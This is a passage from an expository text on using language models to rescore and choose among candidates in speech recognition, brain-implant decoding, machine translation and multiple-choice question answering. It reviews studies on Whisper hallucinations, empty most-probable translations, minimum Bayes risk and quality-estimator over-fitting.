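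On separate test recordings, the same settings cut the word error rate from 5.96% to 5.42%, a 9% reduction. Choosing the best candidate on each list would have given 3.37%, so the method recovered about a fifth of the possible improvement. No method could be expected to recover all of it, because identifying the best candidate requires the correct transcript, and one of 128 candidates may be closest to that transcript partly by luck. On the development set, the list held something better than the recogniser's first choice in 964 cases. The method found the best candidate in only 137 of those cases, but its choice was within one word of the best in 83% of them.

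Novosad concludes that the recogniser lacks linguistic information. The results support this, but the quality of the language model also matters. One of the eleven unsuccessful methods was a trigram language model, which is also a source outside the recogniser but left the error rate at 6.02%. GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019, reached 5.69% with minimum Bayes risk, and combining it with RoBERTa was not significantly better than using RoBERTa alone.

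The method also helps only when the list contains a better transcript than the recogniser's first choice. For speeches in the European Parliament, 91.5% of the lists contained nothing better, and the error rate stayed at about 18.3%. Novosad tried changing the recogniser instead, by training it directly to reduce word errors, but this raised the error rate from 6.7% to at least 12.9%, probably because the recogniser made so few mistakes on the training recordings that there was almost nothing to learn from.

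Adding a language model helps less when the recogniser already contains a good one. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, computes each token from the audio and the tokens it has already produced. *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (Li, Shinozaki and Kawahara, 2026) tested the addition of scores from large language models to six recognisers. To save time, the researchers calculated next-token probabilities in advance and looked them up during recognition. The error rate fell in 28 of 39 combinations of recogniser and recordings, counting the best of four variants each time. Whisper-small improved in all nine tests, by an average of 8.1 percentage points. For the much larger Whisper-large-v3, the best variant ranged from 0.16 points better to 0.30 points worse.

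Li and colleagues explain that Whisper-large-v3 already ranks its candidates well. But on difficult audiobook recordings, choosing the best candidate from each list would have lowered its error rate from 4.34% to 2.46%. The stored table lacked most of the entries that the program looked up, so scoring every candidate directly might have helped more.

### Speech implants

A separate language model is still standard in speech implants, where the signal is much poorer than a sound recording. These devices are for people who can no longer speak clearly. Electrodes record activity in the brain area that controls speech while the person tries to say a sentence. A neural network estimates the intended speech sounds, a decoder with a trigram model turns these into a list of candidate sentences, and a larger language model rescores the list. The system then speaks the top-scoring sentence aloud.

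*Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (Cinà, 2026) compared three rescorers on 978 test sentences from one participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Two are general language models with about 7 billion parameters each, OPT-6.7b and Qwen2.5-7B. The third, Jev, is a commercial model trained to choose from a fixed set of answers and give each one a probability.

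| Rescorer | Published settings | After re-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (decoder alone) | 8.09% | 8.09% |
| OPT-6.7b | 7.80% | 7.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.75% | 7.42% |
| Jev | 7.46% | 6.93% |

Re-tuning changed how the decoder's score weighted the brain signal against the trigram model. With the published settings, the gains from the two general models were not statistically significant, but after re-tuning, all three rescorers were clearly better than the decoder alone. For Jev, the best setting gave the brain signal far more weight relative to the trigram model. Cinà suggests that Jev had replaced the trigram model in scoring which candidates were good English. Always choosing the best candidate would have given an error rate of 2.5%, so here too rescoring missed most of the possible improvement. Cinà also cites an earlier, less accurate implant, for which rescoring cut the error rate from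 23.8% to 17.4%.

The study is too small to rank the rescorers. Cinà notes that differences below about half a percentage point are hard to detect with 978 sentences, and Jev's lead over the other two was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. He had also seen the results before he chose the margin for saying that Jev "matches" the larger models. Jev's size and design are secret, so other researchers cannot find out why it works.

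The gains from OPT-6.7b and Qwen2.5-7B came from scoring each candidate as text. Both models failed when Cinà gave them the whole list, with a letter beside each sentence, and asked for the letter of the most natural one. Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct sentence for 29% of the lists and OPT-6.7b for 27%, while always picking the first candidate would have been right for 68%. When they picked a candidate other than the first, Qwen2.5-7B was right 2.4% of the time and OPT-6.7b 0.2%, compared with 26.6% for Jev.

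Cinà attributes this to position bias, meaning that the answer depends on a label's position in the list and hardly at all on the sentence beside it. Scoring a candidate directly uses the probabilities of its own words, which the model learned to compute. When the model chooses a label instead, only the probability of a letter such as "F" at the end of a long prompt matters, and the model can predict a letter there without comparing the sentences. Both models are small and OPT-6.7b dates from 2022, so the result may not hold for current assistants.

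### Rewriting the transcript

A language model can also write a corrected transcript itself, a method called generative error correction. The model receives one or more of the recogniser's candidates and writes what it predicts the speaker said. This removes the main limit of rescoring, since the right words need not be on the list. But it also removes a safeguard, because every candidate on the list has at least some support from the recording, while a model that works only from text cannot check a new word against the sound. Li and colleagues warn that such a model can introduce hallucinated corrections.

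They trained two correction models on audiobook transcripts and compared them with their lookup method. To make the comparison fair, they accepted only corrections already on the recogniser's list, so their figures don't measure how often free rewriting adds words that nobody said. The larger corrector, with 8 billion parameters, cut Whisper-small's error rate from 15.3% to 9.8% on audiobooks and from 37.4% to 25.2% on meetings. But even with the restriction, it raised the smaller Whisper-base's error rate on meetings from 42.7% to 64.2%.

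### Text that nobody said

Recognisers like Whisper can invent text even without a separate corrector. Because each new token depends partly on the text so far, Whisper can continue a sentence after the speaker has stopped. In one example from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got most of this right and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." A second run added a different instruction about egg wash.

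In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. Whisper added invented text to the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group, and recordings with longer silences were more likely to be affected. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up medical condition or a false name. The true rate of invented text was probably higher, because the researchers looked for passages that changed between two runs and would have missed invented text that stayed the same.

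By December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Chance alone cannot explain the drop, since 83% of the earlier runs on these recordings had gone wrong. Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to an update to Whisper. They found no comparable problem when they ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. But they had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could miss recordings on which only the other services fail.

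A larger follow-up, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), again found invented text only in Whisper, in at least 0.9% of recordings. Speakers with aphasia supplied about 70% of the recordings but accounted for 53 of the 56 confirmed cases. The transcripts date from October 2023, before the update.

More recent tests use recordings with no speech at all. The word error rate is undefined for these recordings because it divides by the number of words spoken, so researchers count how often the recogniser produces any text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which Whisper-large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings, often phrases typical of subtitles. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse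 AutoEncoders* (2026) reports rates of 86.8% for Whisper-large-v3 and 72.6% for Whisper-small on a different set of sounds. Such rates depend heavily on the choice of sounds, and they are weak evidence of how recognisers perform on ordinary recordings, where most of the audio is speech.

Newer recognisers than Whisper have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech and not the Whisper model, tested four of them on recordings of noise, and they produced text for 25% to 36% of the files. A model trained to account for uncertainty in the signal produced text for only 4.5%, but its developers also assembled the test set.

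Rescoring with a language model is unlikely to remove invented text of this kind. Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" after one speaker's unfinished sentence about Cinderella, and a language model would give such a common phrase a good score. A check has to use the audio, for example with a separate program that detects whether anyone is speaking. Mistakes that get through can also spread, because developers use Whisper's transcripts to train other recognisers. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) names Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper as examples.

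## Choosing between translations

In the late 1980s, Jelinek's group at IBM applied its speech formula to translation. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested statistical translation in 1949, but computers were far too slow then and there was hardly any machine-readable text to take statistics from. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990), the group treated a French sentence F as a distorted version of a hidden English sentence E, and the program looked for the E with the highest P(F | E) × P(E). The language model supplied P(E), as in speech recognition. The channel model, here called the translation model, estimated P(F | E), the probability that a translator would turn E into F.

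The noisy-channel formula models translation from English into French, even though the goal is to translate French into English. In 1993 Brown and colleagues called the formula "fanciful at best" as a description of how people translate, but they had a practical reason for using it. Their translation models were crude and put most of their probability on ill-formed French. This did no harm, because the French sentence was already known. If a model gives every well-formed French sentence a thousandth of the probability it should have, the scores of all the English candidates fall by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. An equally crude model that went straight from French to English would have put most of its probability on ill-formed English, and the program would have been unlikely to find a good sentence. The noisy-channel formula avoided this problem because its language model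 gave ill-formed English a low probability.

### Words from one model, order from the other

The 1990 translation model assigned probabilities to how many French words each English word produces, which words those are, and where they appear in the French sentence. When "John does beat the dog" becomes "Le chien est battu par Jean", "does" produces nothing, "beat" produces "est battu", and "par" comes from an invisible extra word. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of producing the French sentence in this particular way.

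The data came from the Canadian parliament, which by law publishes its proceedings in English and French. IBM extracted about three million pairs of sentences, but nobody had marked which French word went with which English one, so the program started by treating all pairings as equally likely. It used these probabilities to weigh the possible pairings in each pair of sentences, recalculated the probabilities from the weighted counts, and repeated the process. After training on 40,000 sentence pairs, it gave "le" a probability of 0.61 as the translation of "the", and "la" 0.18. The top translation of "hear" was "bravo", at 0.992, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

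Brown and colleagues suggest thinking of the translation model as proposing English words and the language model as putting them in order. To test the language model alone, they put the words of each English sentence in an unordered "bag" and searched for the order with the highest probability under a trigram model built for speech recognition. Ten words have about 3.6 million possible orders, so out of 100 randomly chosen sentences, they used only the 38 with fewer than 11 words.

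The model restored 24 of the 38 sentences (63%) exactly. In another 8, it changed the word order but kept the meaning, as when "Now let me mention some of the disadvantages" became "Let me mention some of the disadvantages now". In total, 32 sentences (84%) were acceptable. The other 6 were garbage, as when "In our organization research has two missions" became "In our missions research organization has two."

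Most short stretches of the garbled sentence look normal, including "research organization has" and "organization has two". A trigram model covers only three words at a time, so the missing noun after "two" lowered the sentence's probability only slightly. Brown and colleagues had no doubt that the results would have been worse with longer sentences.

The test was also easier than translation because the bag always contained exactly the right words. When two word orders are both good English, a language model can only pick the more usual one. Given the words of "the man bit the dog", it will probably return "the dog bit the man". In a full translation system, the evidence for the unusual order has to come from the translation model.

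Brown and colleagues then tried the full system on 73 new French sentences from the parliamentary record, with an English vocabulary of 1,000 words. They sorted the results into five groups:

| Result | Sentences | Example of the system's output | Official translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the official translation | 4 | These amendments are certainly necessary. | These amendments are certainly necessary. |
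| Same meaning in other words | 18 | It is still very simple. | Yet it is very simple. |
| Legitimate translation with a different meaning | 13 | I have received this request in effect. | Such a request was made. |
| Good English but not a translation | 11 | Let me give an example in the House. | Let me give the House one example. |
| Ungrammatical | 27 | You need of the whole benefits available. | You need all the help you can get. |

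The system got 48% right if the top three groups count as successes. Correcting its output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 for typing the translations from scratch. The most common failure was bad English, which suggests that the language model was the weak part. It was only a bigram model, with a perplexity of about 78 on this task, and the researchers expected a trigram model to bring that down to about 9.

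As in speech recognition, a bad result could also mean that the search had missed a translation with a higher score. But Brown and colleagues warned that fixing a search error would not necessarily fix the translation, because a better search might find a more probable sentence that was also wrong. Neural translation later had this problem on a large scale.

### Weighted sums of many scores

Later systems translated whole phrases instead of single words. According to *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018), they typically did not follow the noisy-channel formula strictly. They ranked candidates by a weighted sum:

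total = λ₁ × score₁ + λ₂ × score₂ + λ₃ × score₃ + …

In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) credit Franz Och and Hermann Ney (2002), among others, with improving translations by reweighting the terms in this way. The scores could include the language model, translation models in both directions and the number of words. Bayes' theorem uses only the language model and one translation model, each with a weight of 1, but developers added any other score that made the translations better.

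The usual quick measure of translation quality was BLEU, which compares a translation with one or more human translations of the same text. It counts the sequences of one to four words they share, lowers the score if the translation is too short, and reports the result on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU is cheap to run but crude, since a good translation that uses different words may get a low score.

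In 2003 Och published a method for choosing the weights that give the highest BLEU on held-out text. In the example of "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach", the winner changed at a language-model weight of one third. Every sentence in the held-out text has a few such switching points, and the winner stays the same between them. The program can therefore find all the switching points, calculate BLEU once for each interval, keep the best interval and move on to the next weight.

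The language model needed only English text, whereas the translation model needed sentences in both languages, so the language model could learn from much more data. IBM's bigram model had learned from about 12 million words. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) at Google trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. Their models had up to 300 billion n-grams.

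At this scale they used a very simple form of smoothing called Stupid Backoff. If a word sequence occurs in the training text, its score is its relative frequency. If not, the program drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a fixed factor, such as 0.4. In the earlier example, neither "the ruby slippers" nor "ruby slippers" occurs in the training text, and one word in 100,000 is "slippers". With a trigram model, the score is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.00001, or 1.6 in a million.

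These numbers are no longer probabilities, because the values for all the possible next words don't add up to 1. The patent application for the method therefore calls them scores. Perplexity has no clear meaning for such a model, but the model can still rank translations.

*Distributed Language Models* (Brants and Xu, 2009) reports that translation quality rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of the training text, and still did at 2 trillion tokens. Each further gain of that size therefore requires as much new text as has already been used. Going from IBM's 12 million words to 2 trillion tokens takes about 17 doublings.

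A model of this size was hard to use during the search because the program had to request n-grams from other computers over a network. Schwenk (2008) notes that such models were easier to use for rescoring a finished candidate list. *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses With Structured and Web-based Language Models* describes a system that did this with n-grams from up to a trillion words of web text, along with two language models that took account of grammar. Together they raised BLEU by up to 1.6 points.

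### One network instead of two models

From about 2014, neural networks took over both jobs. A neural translation model computes the probability of an English sentence given the French one directly, using the same chain rule as a language model:

log P(E | F) = log P(e₁ | F) + log P(e₂ | e₁, F) + log P(e₃ | e₁ e₂, F) + …

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the English tokens. The formula is the same as a language model's, except that the context for every prediction also includes the French sentence. IBM had avoided a direct model because IBM's crude word-by-word method would have produced bad English. A neural network predicts each English word from the French sentence and all the English words before it, so it learns to translate and to write good English at the same time.

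One early success in neural translation still involved rescoring. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le tested neural networks that translated English into French. The networks scored 34.8 BLEU on their own, against 33.3 for an older phrase-based system. Using the networks to rescore the older system's lists of 1,000 candidate translations raised its score to 36.5.

A network that merges the two models learns from pairs of sentences, so it can't directly use the much larger supply of single-language text. It also loses a check on its output. *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* points out that a noisy-channel system requires the translation to explain the original. An English candidate that leaves out "yesterday" may still be a very likely English sentence, but P(F | E) drops because nothing in the candidate accounts for "hier".

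Yee, Ng and colleagues therefore returned to separate models in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). For German to English, they used a neural channel model, which predicts the German from the English, and a neural language model trained on billions of words. This beat the direct model by up to 3.2 BLEU on the 2017 test set from WMT, an annual translation competition. It also beat a combination of several direct models, so the gain did not come just from using more networks.

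The noisy channel method was slow, because the channel model has to score the whole original sentence again for each candidate. In *Language Models not just for Pre-training*, Bhosale, Yee and colleagues (2020) found that the simple version was up to ten times slower than the alternatives. With approximations, they made it as fast as a combination of direct models and set a new record for translating Romanian into English. They also found that it could do better than the other common way of using plain text, which is to train the translation network on that text first.

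### When the most probable translation is empty

All these systems look for the candidate with the highest score, but they often miss it. Most neural systems use beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the best few partial translations at each step. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that searching more thoroughly improves translations only up to a point. On one English–German test, BLEU peaked when the search kept 10 partial translations. When it kept more, the translations became too short.

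Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found out what happens when the search is perfect. Checking every possibility is out of the question, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe. But every added word lowers the score. As soon as a partial translation scores below the best complete one found so far, the program can discard it and everything that begins with it. This was too slow for practical use but fast enough to run on 2,169 English sentences:

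| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best next word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search keeping 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable German translation was empty for more than half the sentences, and for almost all sentences above 40 tokens. With a larger and better network, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of the sentences. They conclude that neural translation depends on "just the right amount of beam search errors".

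An empty translation can score higher than a good one because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The empty translation has only one token, which marks the end of the text. Suppose the network gives that token a probability of one in 1,000 at the start of a sentence, which seems suitably low. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a total probability of 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000, so the empty translation is about 27 times as probable.

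Banning empty translations didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many of the translations the model scored highest were only slightly longer than that. They also tested fixed lengths on the 48% of sentences for which the slower search finished in time. Beam search scored 37.0 BLEU on these sentences. Exact search also scored 37.0 when its translations had to be as long as those from beam search, and 37.9 when they had to match the length of the human translation.

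A common remedy is to divide each score by the number of words. This raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne regard it as a patch that doesn't fix the model, and note that it has no basis in probability theory. Judging by their figures, length seems to have caused nearly all the loss in quality, at least on these sentences.

### Whether the model or the choice is at fault

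Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the fault lies with the rule of choosing the most probable translation, not with the model. They argue that the most probable outcome can be very untypical. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Nobody would expect to see that sequence, but this does not mean that the coin has been modelled badly.

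To find out which translations were typical of their models, Eikema and Aziz sampled translations at random, choosing each word according to its probability. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence, translating German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English. On the test sentences, the 1,000 samples together covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability for German and less than 1% for the other two languages. For most of the Nepali and Sinhala sentences, and over 40% of the German–English ones, all 1,000 samples were different.

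A sentence has thousands of acceptable translations, and the probability is split among them. The empty translation has no paraphrases, so its probability isn't split. A model can therefore rank it first and still almost never produce it by sampling. In 1,000 samples per test sentence, the empty translation appeared at least once for only 3% to 33% of the sentences, depending on the language pair, and for those sentences it appeared about 1.2 times on average.

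The samples also resembled human translations in length and word choice, while beam search tended to produce shorter sentences with a less natural mix of words. This resemblance is evidence that the models had learned a good deal about translation. But a random sample is not a good translation either. On METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, single samples averaged 22.4 on the test sets, compared with 28.6 for beam search.

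IBM's group had argued that choosing the most probable sentence minimises the chance of error. That is true only if every translation but one counts as an error, and the group says in the same paper that a sentence usually has many acceptable translations. Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk, which picks the candidate with the lowest expected error. They sampled 30 translations of each sentence and chose the one most similar to the others on average. This rules out an empty translation, which resembles none of the others.

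Minimum Bayes risk averaged 28.8, about the same as beam search. It scored higher than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3) and lower for German (34.4 against 37.1). Using the human translation to pick the best of the 30 samples would have given an average of 32.0, so the samples contained better translations than either method produced.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the most probable translation is a bad choice but looks for the reason in what makes particular bad outputs the most probable. In the fixed-length experiments, the most probable translations of a given length, such as 20 words, were as good as the output of beam search, even though their probabilities were also tiny. A low probability alone therefore doesn't make the top translation bad. Competition between short and long translations must also contribute.

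### Learned quality estimators

Current systems mostly use a different model to make the final choice. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in recent WMT competitions rerank candidates, either when translating or when preparing training data. The translation model produces many samples, and one of two methods selects one.

Quality-estimation reranking uses a separate network to predict how good each candidate translation is from the original and that candidate, without a human translation. The best-known estimators were trained on human ratings. The alternative, minimum Bayes risk, compares every candidate with every other, usually with a learned measure of how well one translation matches another. For 512 candidates, quality estimation needs 512 evaluations and minimum Bayes risk needs about 262,000. In the tests by Chen and colleagues,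 however, these comparisons took only 1.4 seconds per passage, while generating the candidates took 53.5 seconds.

*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of choosing among candidate translations, using English and Japanese documents and three translation systems. Choosing between two candidates with one of the best quality estimators raised the average score on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to a human translation, by 2.00 points. Choosing among 32 raised it by 5.09 points. On the longest documents, the gain from 32 candidates was only 2.34 points, partly because many estimators can process only 512 tokens at a time.

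Some sentences need far more candidates than others. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 translations per sentence. With one of their models, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible improvement after 128 candidates, while the rest were still getting better. The model's uncertainty about its next words helped predict a sentence's total gain, but was much less useful for predicting how many candidates the sentence would need. For minimum Bayes risk, differences in meaning among the existing candidates were the best sign that more would help.

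Sakai and colleagues use the noisy-channel formula within minimum Bayes risk. Many similarity measures give a different score when the candidate and the translation it is compared with are swapped, so their method combines the scores from both directions with two further terms and weights each of the four separately. The best weights depended mostly on the measure and much less on the task. The "probabilities" in the formula are rescaled similarity scores and do not come from a language model.

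### Over-fitting the estimator

An estimator has more chances to make a mistake when the candidate list is longer. The higher-scoring of two candidates is probably the better one, but the highest-scoring of 512 may be the one whose quality the estimator overrates the most.

Mrozinski and colleagues saw this with an estimator called EAPrompt, which prompts a general language model to list the errors in a translation and subtracts points for each. A nonsensical translation may lose points for only one major error, while an understandable but flawed one loses points for several. If the language model fails to produce a proper list, the translation gets a perfect score. With the translation model ALMA-7B, using EAPrompt to choose between two candidates raised the score on COMET, another learned measure, from 72.62 to 72.88, but choosing among 32 lowered it to 71.30. Two other measures still showed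 some improvement over no reranking.

Good estimators can have the same problem. To save time, Chen and colleagues generated candidates eight at a time and stopped when the best score had barely changed over several rounds. They compared the results with those from all 512 candidates. These are the figures for Hy-MT2, their strongest translation model, on the WMT test set from 2024:

| Method | Candidates | Score used for choosing | Overlap with human translation (chrF++) | Error penalty from a language model |
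|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation | Stopped early | 0.829 | 48.77 | −2.03 |
| Quality estimation | All 512 | 0.837 | 47.67 | −2.37 |
| Minimum Bayes risk | Stopped early | 0.872 | 49.85 | −1.78 |
| Minimum Bayes risk | All 512 | 0.873 | 49.86 | −1.79 |

Higher is better in the last three columns, so a penalty closer to zero means fewer or less serious errors. Using all 512 candidates instead of stopping early raised the quality estimator's score for its choice but lowered both outside measures. Stopping early was also about nine times as fast. Minimum Bayes risk showed no such decline, probably because a strange candidate that happens to score well on the measure must still resemble hundreds of others to be chosen.

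More candidates did not always hurt. With Qwen3-8B, a weaker translator, using all 512 candidates improved the error penalty on the 2025 test set from −18.60 to −18.24, although overlap with the human translation fell from 31.81 to 30.32. When most candidates are poor, the better chance of finding a decent one may outweigh the estimator's mistakes.

Over-fitting is easy to miss if the same kind of model both chooses the translation and scores it. Mrozinski and colleagues compared two estimators for choosing among 32 candidates from ALMA-7B. One belongs to the COMET family, and the other prompts a general language model for a score out of 100. When COMET scored the chosen translations, the COMET estimator's choices scored higher, at 77.81 against 76.54. When a different language model scored them with nearly the same prompt, the prompted estimator's choices scored higher, at 60.81 against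 58.32. Only human judges could settle which estimator chooses better translations.

Human judges may also notice errors that all the automatic measures share. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues cite evidence that quality estimators can have a gender bias, which the chosen translations inherit. For example, if an English sentence mentions a doctor without indicating their sex, the candidates in a language with gendered nouns may include a masculine and a feminine version. An estimator that scores masculine versions slightly higher will choose the masculine one whenever the two are otherwise equally good.

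## Choosing between answers to a question

By 2004 researchers had extended the noisy-channel idea from speech to translation, document search, summarising and question answering. In *Language modelling's generative model*, the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones (2004) asked whether it still made sense for these tasks. She accepted it for speech, because a speaker produces a string of words and the hearer wants to recover it. Translation has no such original to recover, since nobody translating Shakespeare into Turkish believes that he wrote in Turkish and that the English text is a damaged copy. She conceded that the method might translate very well, but called it "all hocus-pocus" as an intellectual account of translation. The problem is worse for question answering, because if the program only recovers an answer that the questioner already has, the questioner had no reason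 to ask.

Spärck Jones objects to the explanation, but the calculation is valid without it. Bayes' theorem holds whether or not one text gave rise to the other, so a program can look for the answer with the highest P(answer | question) without assuming that anyone had that answer in mind. She considered this reply herself, saying that one could treat language modelling as a convenient technology for getting one text from another and judge it by its results.

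She wanted a better account and tried two. The first treats all the tasks as kinds of paraphrase, in which a program makes a new text from a given one. This correctly describes a summary as something we make rather than recover, but it doesn't explain what a summary is, which only the training examples show. The second account, from the speech researcher Rich Schwartz, is that people who type a query have a rough idea of the words a useful document would contain, and the query is their imperfect attempt to express it. She found this more attractive than the recovery account, but doubted that it explained what the tasks have in common.

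Spärck Jones also predicted that language modelling would reach a plateau "somewhere on the side of the mountain, not on the top". She reasoned that it depends on data volume and deals in averages, so it would not fit any individual situation really well.

The prediction has failed for models that people ask directly, although something like her plateau appears when a model only ranks statements. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 models with 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters on 88,910 multiple-choice questions. For ranking, they turned each option into a full statement and took the one with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. For prompting, they showed the model the question with its options and asked for the answer. Ranking accuracy rose slowly with model size and levelled off. Prompting accuracy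 was lower than ranking accuracy in many small models, but it rose steeply with size, and its best-fitting curve has no ceiling.

The ceiling for ranking is low partly because the test's statements for each question share most of their words, and the top two nearly always had almost equal perplexities. But her argument about averages is also weaker now. A trigram model averages over every place in the training text where the same two words occurred. A neural network predicts from all the text it is given, including the question and any background, which is far more specific to the situation. She was also writing long before developers trained such models on ratings and checked answers.

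### Pronoun puzzles

The simplest way to choose an answer with a language model is to score each option as a continuation of the question and pick the one with the highest score. This is rescoring, as in speech recognition, except that the test writer supplies the candidates and there is no recording to check them against.

Language models had an early success with puzzles about pronouns. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," people know at once that "it" means the trophy, and that changing "big" to "small" would make it the suitcase. In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed a set of such puzzles, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as a test of common sense. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and scored the two resulting sentences with a language model.

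Trinh and Le compared two scores. The full score is the probability of the whole sentence, and the partial score is the probability of only the words after the candidate, here "is too big". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "the suitcase" a probability of 0.03 in the pronoun's place and "the trophy" 0.01, and that "is too big" has a probability of 0.002 after "the suitcase" and 0.004 after "the trophy". The full score is higher for the suitcase (0.00006 against 0.00004), because the model gave that phrase a higher probability before processing the rest of the sentence. The partial score is higher for the trophy, the correct answer. Trinh and Le found that many of the full score's mistakes arose in this way.

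On 273 Winograd puzzles, the best earlier system got 52.8% right, which guessing could easily match. A single word-level model from Trinh and Le got 53.8% with the full score and 56.4% with the partial score, and a combination of 14 models got 63.7%. Some of this gain came from extra training text that they selected for its overlap with the test questions, though not the answers. On an easier set of 60 puzzles, they got 70.0%, compared with an earlier 66.7%, a difference of two puzzles.

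Larger models soon did much better. GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, got 88.3% of the 273 puzzles right using the partial score, without further training. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that models with additional training on such puzzles had already passed 90% by 2019.

### Four ways to score an option

In the pronoun puzzles, the partial score compares the same few words in two contexts. Most multiple-choice tests instead have one question and several options that differ in length and wording. GPT-3 could write answers freely, but for these tests *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the report on GPT-3, compared the probabilities of the options, often after a few solved examples. Because the options differed, the researchers adjusted the scores. For most tests they used the average log-probability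 per token. For three tests (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE), they divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", because this had worked better on held-out questions.

Without solved examples, GPT-3 got 68.8% on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, 51.4% on the hard part, and 57.6% on OpenBookQA, another science test. Guessing would give about 25% on each.

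Evaluators now mostly choose among four scores:

| Score | Reason to use it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole option | Simple, and needs no adjustment | Favours short options and common wording |
| Average log-probability per token | Removes the automatic penalty for length | Favours options whose later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones |
| Probability with the question, divided by probability without it | Removes the advantage of common wording | Removes it even where common wording is a sign of a correct answer |
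| Probability of the letter A, B, C or D, after a prompt that lists the options | Length has no direct effect, and the model can compare the options | Works only if the model connects each letter with its option |

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, use the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options include "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives them these probabilities:

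| Option | With the question | Without the question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 0.020 | 0.010 | 2 |
| Whirlpool bath | 0.012 | 0.001 | 12 |

"Puddle" has the higher raw probability, but "whirlpool bath" scores higher after division because the question makes it 12 times as likely and "puddle" only twice as likely. Averaging the log probability per token could also put "whirlpool bath" first. If "puddle" is one token and "whirlpool bath" is three, their averages are −3.91 and −1.47. But these averages depend on how the model splits words into tokens, so some evaluators divide by the number of bytes instead, which measures length the same way for every model.

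Bayes' theorem shows what the division does. Writing A for an option and Q for the question:

P(A | Q) / P(A) = P(Q | A) / P(Q)

Dividing P(A | Q) by P(A) ranks the options by P(Q | A), or how well each would account for the question, because P(Q) is the same for every option. In noisy-channel terms, this keeps the channel model and drops the language model. A speech recogniser needs the language model because people say some things more often than others. In a multiple-choice test, the test writer may have worded the wrong options as naturally as the right one, so P(A) may not help to tell them apart.

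### Surface form competition

Holtzman and colleagues argue that raw probability has a deeper problem than length. As in translation, a language model splits its probability among many ways of saying the same thing, but a multiple-choice question lists only one of them. Asked about submerging oneself in water, the model may put most of its probability on "a bathtub" or "bathtub", which are good answers but aren't on the list. That leaves little for the correct option, "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option can score higher. They call this surface form competition. In another example, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the correct option is written "U.S. of A."

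Their remedy is the division described above, with a short neutral phrase in place of the question, such as "because" for a question about causes. They compared the scores on 16 sets of questions, and the table below shows the results for the largest GPT-3 on five of them. The "no question" column shows how often the most probable option after the neutral phrase alone was correct.

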